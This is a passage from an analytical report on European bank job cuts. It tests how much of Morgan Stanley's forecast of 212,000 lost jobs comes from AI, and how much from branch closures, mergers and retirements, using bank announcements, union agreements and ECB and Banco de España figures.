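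If only 30% of UniCredit's Italian staff are in central functions, the 50% in Morgan Stanley's note implies that the bank's other countries have a much higher share, that "back office" covers more than "central functions", or both. UniCredit may be aiming to repeat in Germany, Austria and eastern Europe what it has done in Italy.

Automation contributed to the Italian change but seems to explain only part of it. Over four years, UniCredit centralised and automated enough back-office work to free 2,500 people, whom it redeployed. A 2024 agreement with unions combined the other routes. Za's *UniCredit inks jobs deal with unions in corporate centre downsizing* reports that the bank sent 1,000 people into early retirement and hired 500. It also retrained 600 employees and moved most of them to branches, according to Business Recorder. If all 1,600 retired or retrained employees came from the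 central offices and none of the new hires went there, those offices lost 1,600 people while the bank's headcount fell by only 500.

A later agreement changed the total even less. UniCredit let 484 people leave voluntarily and brought in 436 apprentices under 30, mainly for the commercial network, according to Reuters' *UniCredit, unions agree on staffing deal, FABI says* (2025). The net loss of 48 jobs doesn't show how many people left and joined.

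### Cuts through retirement

Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, also relied on an agreement with unions when it announced 9,000 departures in October 2024. Of these, 7,000 were in Italy and 2,000 in its international divisions, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Push Sees Italy’s Intesa Axing 9,000 Jobs in ‘Generational’ Shift* (2024). Two weeks earlier, its rival BPER had announced a cut of about 10%, partly because it expected AI to raise productivity. BPER expected this when AI tools were much weaker than they are now and few banks had measured a gain from them.

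Tens of thousands of Deutsche Bank employees will retire in the coming years, and chief executive Christian Sewing sees AI as the key to coping without them, according to wallstreetONLINE's *35 Prozent weniger Mitarbeiter?* (2026). The 35% in the headline would be about 31,500 of the bank's roughly 90,000 employees, so it probably refers to the share who will retire rather than a target for job cuts.

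In a plan like this, employees leave for other reasons, and AI affects how many of them the bank replaces. If 100 back-office employees retire and AI lets the bank manage with 40 new ones, AI has removed 60 jobs, but the bank may never announce 60 job cuts. Attributing all 60 to AI would overstate its effect if the bank couldn't have found 100 suitable recruits anyway, because some of those posts would have stayed empty without AI.

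Announced cuts therefore probably understate AI's effect at banks with many older employees.

### Is AI the cause?

Barclays is the clearest example of the dispute. When journalists asked how many of its 5,000 cuts were due to AI, its chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, gave no number. He said that investment in technology and simpler processes were "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains that you've seen so far", according to Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. He called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake" for now, but expected it to matter more in future.

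Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, accused Barclays of "using AI as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". The chief executive helped her case by telling reporters that AI was only the icing, not the main reason for the cuts. But his remark also weakens her accusation, because an employer using AI as an excuse would be unlikely to play down its role.

Graham said Unite recognised the need to embrace the technology but wanted employers to retrain people so that they could stay. Barclays pointed to a £150 million investment in employees' skills by 2030. That is about £1,700 over roughly four years for each of the 88,000 people who would remain, which would pay for courses but not for many long periods of retraining.

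Most outside experts took a position between the two. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, said the announcement showed that AI was beginning to affect employment at banks, but that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell thought banks hadn't yet made big moves towards widespread use of AI. Norman (2026), in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*, was more willing to treat the cuts as the start of an AI trend.

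Industry statements about the cause of the cuts are weak evidence, because bankers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. Investors like to hear that a bank is using AI well, but employees and politicians may punish an executive who says that software is replacing people. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered learned this from the reaction to his "human capital" remark. Norman (2026) recalls in *From mild to wild* that on the day Winters announced the cuts, another senior banker told journalists over lunch that AI was having no material effect on jobs.

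A better test is whether the bank could have made the same cut with the software it had in 2020. Past plans suggest that it often could:

- UniCredit planned to cut 18,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, by 2018. The cuts fell especially on corporate centres, where it had duplicate support functions in Munich and Milan, according to Euromoney's *UniCredit strategy review prompts drastic cuts*.
- A 2014 agreement at the same bank aimed to remove 2,400 FTEs in Italy by offering incentives to people near retirement, as Eurofound records. This is the route that Morgan Stanley recommended 12 years later.
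- Barclays considered up to 2,000 cuts in 2023, mainly in the back office, as part of a plan to save £1 billion. Fortune (2023) describes this as a way to raise profitability and does not mention AI as the reason.

Banks were already cutting central functions, sometimes by more than 10%, before generative AI could do any of the work, so some of the cuts in the January forecast would probably have happened without it.

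Mergers are another cause, because a combined bank doesn't need two payment departments, whatever software it uses. UBS had cut more than 15,000 jobs since it bought Credit Suisse in 2023, and has an internal target of 35,000, according to EMARKETER. If UBS is among Morgan Stanley's 35 banks and reaches its target by 2030, the remaining 20,000 or so job losses would equal almost a tenth of the 212,000. UniCredit may also have had a merger in mind. Za points out that smaller offices in Milan would be an advantage if UniCredit combined with Commerzbank, since Germany would then become its main market.

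The test result is different for Barclays' developers. Cross said the bank needs fewer of them because AI makes them more productive, and AI is very good at coding. AI is also a plausible cause of ABN AMRO's planned cuts in customer service and anti-money-laundering work, although the end of the Dutch hiring drive explains some of the anti-money-laundering cuts.

Much of the rest comes from a mixture of simpler workflows and AI that even the banks may be unable to separate. Standard Chartered merged more than 100 applications in operations into 30 standard workflows, which saves labour and makes it easier for an AI agent to do the remaining steps. If the bank then needs 15% fewer people, it has no obvious way to divide the saving between the simpler workflows and the AI.

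AI seems to be a minor cause of the cuts banks have already made and a larger one in their plans for 2028 to 2030. The later cuts are less certain, because they depend on gains that most banks haven't yet measured. Some employers have regretted cutting jobs early. In a February 2026 survey of 600 human resources professionals by Careerminds, an outplacement firm, more than half said their organisation had rehired for roles it had eliminated within the previous six months. The survey covered employers in general, so the rate at banks could be quite different.

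### Do the plans match the forecast?

The banks' plans match Morgan Stanley's forecast better on the size of the cuts than on which jobs they affect. ABN AMRO, Standard Chartered and Barclays together have about 195,000 employees and plan to cut roughly 17,850 jobs, or 9%. Adding HSBC's possible 20,000 leaves the average at about 9%. But these banks were included because their job cuts made headlines, and others among the 35 may plan much smaller reductions. Standard Chartered's hiring elsewhere could also offset much of its cut.

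Most plans focus on staff who don't deal directly with customers, but they usually define that group more broadly than Morgan Stanley's four functions, and none gives a separate number for risk management. Barclays is targeting developers, and Standard Chartered will shrink functions that include them. ABN AMRO's plan includes customer service, and HSBC's includes wealth advisers. A forecast of cuts in "support functions and customer service" would describe the plans better than one limited to central services.

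| Bank | Number | Functions | Route | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | 5,200 FTEs, net, from 2024 to 2028 | Whole bank; up to 35% in customer service, operations and AML | About half attrition, the rest mainly voluntary redundancy | Simpler organisation, fewer old systems, AI |
| Standard Chartered | About 7,650 by 2030 | Corporate functions, including technology | Attrition, redeployment and probably redundancy | Automation and AI, simpler processes |
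| HSBC | About 20,000, under study | Not settled; separate reports of cuts to UK wealth advisers | Not settled | AI, according to press reports |
| Barclays | About 5,000 in 2026 | About 60% support functions, including developers | Subject to consultation with staff | Mainly technology investment and simplification, with some AI |
| UniCredit | No total; back office from 50% to 25% of staff | Back office | Early retirement and redeployment to branches, judging by past agreements | Smaller central offices, automation |
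| Intesa Sanpaolo | 9,000, announced in 2024 | Not specified | Departures agreed with unions | AI and lower costs |
| Deutsche Bank | No AI target; tens of thousands will retire | Whole bank | Attrition | Retirement, with AI making up for lost staff |
| UBS | 35,000 in total, more than 15,000 already gone | Duplicate jobs across the merged bank | Attrition and redundancy | Purchase of Credit Suisse |

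## How job losses from branch closures differ

Some of the 212,000 job losses that Morgan Stanley forecast at the end of 2025 will come from closing branches, which European banks were already doing on a large scale before generative AI. Deutsche Bank, for example, planned to cut 2,000 retail banking jobs in 2025 and is still shrinking its branch network, EMARKETER reports. Most of the people who lose their jobs this way are front-office staff. Branch closures depend mainly on customers no longer coming in, not on software that can read contracts or investigate alerts.

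### Why a branch closes

When a customer pays a bill at the counter, a clerk checks who they are and types in the account number and the amount. In an app, the customer does much of that work by typing in the details, and ordinary fixed-rule software does the rest.

Visits then fall, but the bank still pays for rent, security and at least two or three employees, however few people come in. Suppose a branch costs €500,000 a year and gets 50,000 visits, or €10 per visit. If visits fall to 20,000 and the bank cuts the cost to €400,000 by not replacing two people who leave, each visit costs €20. If the bank closes the branch, some of the remaining visitors will start using the app and others will go to another branch nearby, which may need one more clerk. The bank saves most of the €400,000, and the extra visitors may keep that branch open longer.

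In Spain, the share of internet users who bank online rose from 40.9% in 2010 to 80.8% in 2024, according to a study by the research institute Funcas, reported in Crónica Económica. Funcas (2025) found that customers prefer digital channels for everyday transactions but want direct help with more specialised services, so counter clerks are more at risk than mortgage advisers. NatWest also cited digital banking as a reason for a round of British closures, saying that 80% of its current-account holders use digital services, according to Finextra's *UK banks closed third of branches in last five years*.

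Apps were one of several causes of branch closures in Spain. Berges, Troiano and Rojas (2019), in *Downsizing, productivity and efficiency in the Spanish banking system*, divide the closures into three periods. From 2009 to 2012, they came mainly from mergers. From 2012 to 2015, the terms of Spain's bank bailout required closures and staff cuts, and healthier banks then did the same. Digital competition became a main reason only after 2015, together with very low interest rates, which made branches that mostly collected deposits less valuable.

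### Branches and employees since 2008

Banks in the EU, which then included Britain, closed about 75,000 branches between 2008 and 2019, or 31% of the total, according to *IA y empleo en el sector bancario (2025–2035)* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026). Their workforce fell 21–22%, from about 3.3 million to 2.6 million. By 2024 Europe had 126,952 branches, 43% fewer than in 2008, according to European Banking Federation figures in El Cronista's *Cierre masivo de sucursales bancarias en todo el país*.

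Closures have since slowed. The ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) reports 122,889 bank offices at the end of 2025. The table compares 2025 with two earlier years, using the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2020) and *Indicadores financieros estructurales de la UE* (2024).

| Year | Change in bank offices | Change in bank employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −6.3% | −0.9% |
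| 2023 | −3.1% | −0.8% |
| 2025 | −2.6% | −0.8% |

Banks closed offices less than half as fast in 2025 as in 2019, but employment fell at almost the same rate in both years. The number of closures is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs banks cut in a given year. The ECB describes the 2019 and 2023 figures as averages, so they may not be exactly comparable with the 2025 figures.

Over a longer period the two are more closely related. Berges and colleagues give these changes between 2007 and 2017:

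| Country | Branches | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | −48% | −32% |
| Spain | −38% | −32% |
| Portugal | −28% | −25% |
| Italy | −19% | −13% |
| Germany | −18% | −8% |
| France | −3% | −3% |

Countries that closed more branches generally lost more bank jobs, but employment usually fell by a smaller percentage than the number of branches. This would happen if many bank employees never worked in a branch and some branch staff moved to other jobs in the bank.

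British banks at first cut staff faster than branches. Between 2007 and 2011, the number of branches fell by 7%, from 12,425 to 11,586, while the workforce fell by 10%, from 505,661 to 454,087. The economists Santiago Carbó and Carlos Ocaña compiled these figures, which appear in a document from the Basque ombudsman, Ararteko (2022). The financial crisis is a more likely explanation than banking apps for cuts that early.

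Most British closures came later. Finextra reports that official figures, which also include building societies and credit unions, show a 34% fall in open branches, from 10,410 in 2019 to 6,870 in 2024. Wilson's *Bank branch closures* reports that the consumer organisation Which? has counted a nearly identical number of closures, 6,872, since January 2015. Which? says this is 69% of the network, which would leave only about 3,100 branches, so the two sources must define a branch differently. By mid-August 2026 banks had closed another 214 branches that year, and they planned to close 100 more by the end of December.

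### Branch staff and central staff in Spain

Spain's central bank has published separate figures for bank employees who work in branches and those who don't. It calls the second group "central services", which includes developers and traders and is much broader than the four functions in Morgan Stanley's forecast.

The table uses the Banco de España's *Structure and composition of the banking system in 2007* and its reports for 2009 and 2010. The last column is calculated from the totals and the branch figures.

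| Year | Change in branch staff | Change in all other staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | +2.6% | About +13% |
| 2009 | −3.3% | Between −2% and −3% |
| 2010 | −2.8% | About −0.3% |

Central staff grew much faster than branch staff before the crisis and shrank more slowly once it began. At the end of 2010, Spanish lenders had about 192,000 employees in branches and 72,000 elsewhere. They lost about 5,800 jobs that year, roughly 5,550 of them in branches.

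The same pattern seems to have continued for years. Berges and colleagues found that cuts up to 2018 fell more on branch employees than on central staff, who had more work because of new regulation, data analysis and the collection of business information. According to the union CCOO Servicios' *El papel de las plantillas en el futuro del sector financiero*, two-thirds of the 23,294 people Spanish lenders hired between 2009 and 2018 went into central services. The business school IESE notes that closing a branch saves on staff and premises but rarely reduces the cost of central services at the same time.

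The only figure for 2024 is an estimate by Rodríguez Fernández, who puts 50% to 55% of Spanish bank employees in a group that combines the commercial network with skilled technical staff. If that group is roughly the same as branch staff, their number fell from 192,000 in 2010 to between 82,000 and 90,000 in 2024, while the number of other employees rose slightly, from 72,000 to between 74,000 and 82,000. The categories don't match well, so the size of the rise is unreliable. But the estimate is consistent with branches having accounted for nearly all of the roughly 100,000 jobs lost.

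The number of employees per branch can overstate growth in branch staffing. It divides all bank employees by the number of branches, so it rises when a bank closes branches and keeps its head-office staff. Rodríguez Fernández reports that the ratio in Spain rose from 5.9 in 2008 to 9.2 in 2023 and takes this to mean that the remaining branches have more staff. If Spain still had 72,000 central employees in 2024, each branch would have had about 5.3 people, up from 4.4 in 2010, a much smaller increase than the ratio suggests.

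Since 2022, employment and branch numbers in Spain have moved in opposite directions. The Banco de España's *Entidades de crédito y EFC. Número de empleados* shows employment rising from 162,741 to 167,807 by the end of 2024. Its *Número de oficinas operativas y de representación de las entidades de crédito* shows the number of branches falling from 17,735 to 17,450 over the same two years. Rodríguez Fernández attributes the 2024 growth in employment almost entirely to the hiring of technology staff.

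Morgan Stanley therefore expects cuts mainly among the kind of staff that Spanish banks have tended to keep, so past branch closures are poor evidence of how quickly a bank can shrink its central services. This is only a weak objection to the forecast, because banks kept these staff partly to read the extra documents and check the extra data that new rules created, and AI can now do much of that work.

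### What happened to the staff and the towns

Most Spanish branch workers who lost their jobs left under agreements with unions. CCOO Servicios counts 112,150 departures through early retirement and collective redundancy between 2009 and 2018, mostly on negotiated terms. In 2021 CaixaBank agreed another 6,452 departures with its unions after taking over Bankia, and BBVA agreed about 2,935, according to Rodríguez Fernández. These figures don't show how many people found other work or what it paid.

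The departures saved banks less than one might expect. Berges and colleagues found that the average cost of an employee rose from €66,000 to €72,000 in the decade to 2018, about as fast as prices, even though early retirement removed older employees, who usually cost more. The average rose because banks record severance as a staff cost and because a larger share of the remaining employees worked in central services, where labour costs were higher in every age group.

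The higher cost of central services staff makes Morgan Stanley's savings estimate harder to explain. Its figures imply that the employees who leave cost less than average, but in Spain branch staff cost less than central staff. The analysts may have been thinking of payment clerks, who probably earn less than most head-office staff, or their forecast may include many branch jobs.

Closures also leave some places without a bank branch. By the end of 2021, about 4,500 Spanish municipalities, with 3.5% of the population, had no branch, according to CCOO Servicios' *Plantillas del sector financiero* (2022). The number of people per branch had risen from 1,491 to 2,450 in six years. This would mean more work for the remaining branch staff if people still visited branches as often, but many don't.

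Banks have replaced some of the lost services without replacing the branches. El Cronista's *Cierran BBVA, CaixaBank, Santander y Sabadell* describes an agreement between banks in Spain and the post office to help people withdraw cash in rural areas. The number of municipalities with no in-person access to banking fell by 167 in 2022 and by another 10 in 2023, according to the Banco de España's *La accesibilidad presencial a los servicios bancarios en España*.

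British banks share "banking hubs", where customers of any major bank can use a counter. Which? reports that there are 240 of them. Each participating bank usually sends an employee one day a week, though not every bank sends someone to every hub. If five banks do, their visits add up to one full-time job per hub, or about 240 across the country, plus the counter staff. Hubs can therefore keep a basic service in many towns while replacing very few of the jobs lost to closures.

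Banking hubs don't replace everything a branch did. Wilson notes that many offer fewer services and most are closed at weekends. Age UK, a charity for older people, found that three in four people aged 65 or older still want to do some of their banking face to face. Half want to deposit money that way, and 29% want help with managing an account after a death.

### The two kinds of job loss compared

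The table compares a typical branch closure with a typical use of AI in central services.

| | Branch closure | AI in central services |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Customers visit less, or a merger leaves two branches on one street | Software takes over reading, comparing and recording |
| Who does the work afterwards | Customers, other branches and call centres | Software, with employees checking some or all of it |
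| Jobs and skills | Counter clerks, advisers and branch managers, who deal with people | Processors and analysts, who deal with files and data |
| Location | Towns and suburbs across the country | Head-office cities and service centres, some of them abroad |
| Visibility to customers | High, because the door is shut | Low, unless something goes wrong |
| Pace | A whole team on one date | Often one unfilled vacancy at a time |
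| Main limit | Access-to-cash rules and local opposition | Supervision of control functions, old systems and the cost of errors |
| How to measure it | Count branches and their staff | Compare staff hours per case before and after |

Banks probably meet more opposition when job losses are visible. In 2021 Spain had its first bank strike in 40 years, Rodríguez Fernández writes, and Scope Ratings' *Spanish banks* (2021) links the strikes at CaixaBank and protests at BBVA to layoffs and branch closures. A town council may campaign to save the only branch on the high street. The union may notice when a payments department 200 kilometres away doesn't replace a retired investigator, but the council is unlikely to.

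The rules that limit each kind of loss protect a service rather than the number of jobs. When a British bank decides to close a branch, LINK, which runs the country's cash-machine network, assesses the effect on the community and can recommend a banking hub. The figures in LINK's *Bank branches & Banking Hubs* (2025) work out at about one recommended hub for every eight closures. The Financial Conduct Authority can delay a closure but can't keep a branch open indefinitely, according to Wilson. Supervisors of control functions similarly assess the quality of a bank's checks, not its headcount.

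These limits could still affect the pace differently. A bank can meet the access rules by helping to pay for a hub, which costs much less than running a branch. To convince a supervisor that software can close money-laundering alerts, it needs evidence about the cases the software missed, which may take years to collect. Rodríguez Fernández expects European regulation to slow automation in credit scoring, risk management and compliance for this reason.

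Closures are also much easier to measure. Anyone can count branches, and some authorities have long collected branch staff numbers. The Banco de Portugal's *Anexo à Instrução nº 18/97* (1997), for instance, includes a quarterly form for banks to report how many employees they had in central services and how many in branches. Similar figures from the 35 banks in the forecast would show where the losses fall, but not how many were due to AI.

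### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a bank closes a branch with eight employees. Three retire early and five become advisers who talk to customers by video from an office in the nearest city. The bank has lost three jobs to the closure and none to AI, and the five advisers are still front-office staff. But statistics like Spain's, which separate branch employees from everyone else, would show the branch network losing eight people and "central services" gaining five. Part of the apparent growth in Spanish central services may have come from moves like this. If AI later writes the advisers' notes and the bank needs only four of them, the fourth job loss is due to AI, even though the job began in a branch.

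Branch closures can also eliminate back-office jobs in cash processing. These staff order banknotes for branches, count what comes back and investigate any differences. If a bank closes ten of the 100 branches a cash centre serves, the centre has less to count but the bank still needs it. After 60 closures, the bank may merge it with another centre and cut 30 jobs. Those back-office jobs fit Morgan Stanley's description of central services, even though branch closures caused the cuts. The cuts may also come years after the first closures, when people are more likely to blame AI.

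An AI assistant in a banking app can also contribute to branch closures. Suppose a bank will close a branch when visits fall to half their 2023 level. If visits fall by 8% a year, the branch will close in 2032. If an assistant that helps people unblock cards and dispute payments makes visits fall by 11% a year from the start, the branch will close at the end of 2029, more than two years earlier. A forecast of job losses by 2030 would include the branch's losses only if the assistant were in use, while a forecast to 2035 would include them either way.

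A bank could measure this effect by giving the assistant to customers in some areas first and comparing how quickly branch visits fall there and elsewhere. Without that comparison, it seems reasonable to attribute a closure to AI only if the bank can show that the branch would otherwise have stayed open through the period in question.

### How many of the 212,000 are left for AI?

Morgan Stanley has not published how many of the 212,000 job losses it attributes to AI and how many to branch closures. Press reports such as FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI* name both causes but don't give a figure for each.

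A rough estimate of how the pace of closures affects job losses requires the number of branch employees at the 35 banks, which press reports don't give. If the EU's 122,889 bank offices had five employees each, they would employ about 614,000 people, a little under a quarter of the 2.6 million who worked for EU banks in 2019. Bank employment has fallen since then, so a quarter is a reasonable guess for the branch share. That would mean about 530,000 branch employees among the 2.12 million in the forecast.

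The table shows job losses if banks close branches for five years at either the 2025 rate or the 2019 rate. Since some branch employees will move to other jobs in the bank, it also shows the losses if only half the jobs in closed branches disappear.

| Branches closed each year | Closed after five years | Jobs in closed branches that disappear | Job losses from closures | Left for AI and other causes |
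|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 12% | All | 66,000 | 146,000 |
| 2.6% | 12% | Half | 33,000 | 179,000 |
| 6.3% | 28% | All | 147,000 | 65,000 |
| 6.3% | 28% | Half | 74,000 | 138,000 |

AI and other causes could therefore account for between 31% and 84% of the forecast job losses. The other causes include mergers, simpler processes and new core systems, so the share due to AI alone is smaller. UBS's remaining cuts after its purchase of Credit Suisse could account for about another 20,000 jobs.

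The third row fits the forecast badly. If most of the 212,000 job losses are in central services, as the press reports suggest, closures can't account for 147,000 of them unless they also remove many back-office jobs. Morgan Stanley's analysts probably assumed slower closures or expected many branch employees to stay with their banks.

The ECB's figures suggest that AI had little net effect on bank employment by the end of 2025. If a quarter of bank employees work in branches, and branch staff fell as fast as the number of offices, closures alone would have reduced total employment by about 0.66% in 2025, compared with an actual fall of 0.80%. Banks may have cut some jobs because of AI and hired people elsewhere, which would hide part of the effect, but a large effect seems unlikely.

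Employment would also have to fall much faster than it did in 2025 for the forecast to come true. A 10% cut over five years means losing about 2.1% of jobs a year. At the 2025 rate, the banks in the forecast would lose only about 83,000 jobs by the end of 2030, including those lost to branch closures. That rate comes from ECB data on all EU banks, and the 35 banks in Morgan Stanley's forecast may be cutting faster.

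Rodríguez Fernández estimates job losses from AI alone, though only for Spain. His model multiplies the number of people in each occupation by the occupation's exposure to AI, the share of exposed tasks that software can automate, the share that banks will actually automate and the rate at which banks adopt AI. It then subtracts the new technology jobs he expects. In his central scenario, Spanish banks lose between 12,000 and 23,000 jobs by 2035, or 7% to 14% of the total.

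Rodríguez Fernández calls his estimate consistent with Morgan Stanley's 10%, but it leaves out branch closures unrelated to AI and covers ten years instead of five. If the losses came at an even pace, AI would remove about 4% to 7% of Spanish bank jobs by 2030. In a total cut of 10%, closures and other causes would then account for the remaining three to six percentage points. However, he says the ten-year horizon is a convention and that five years could be just as plausible if adoption keeps accelerating. In that case, AI could account for most or all of a 10% cut.
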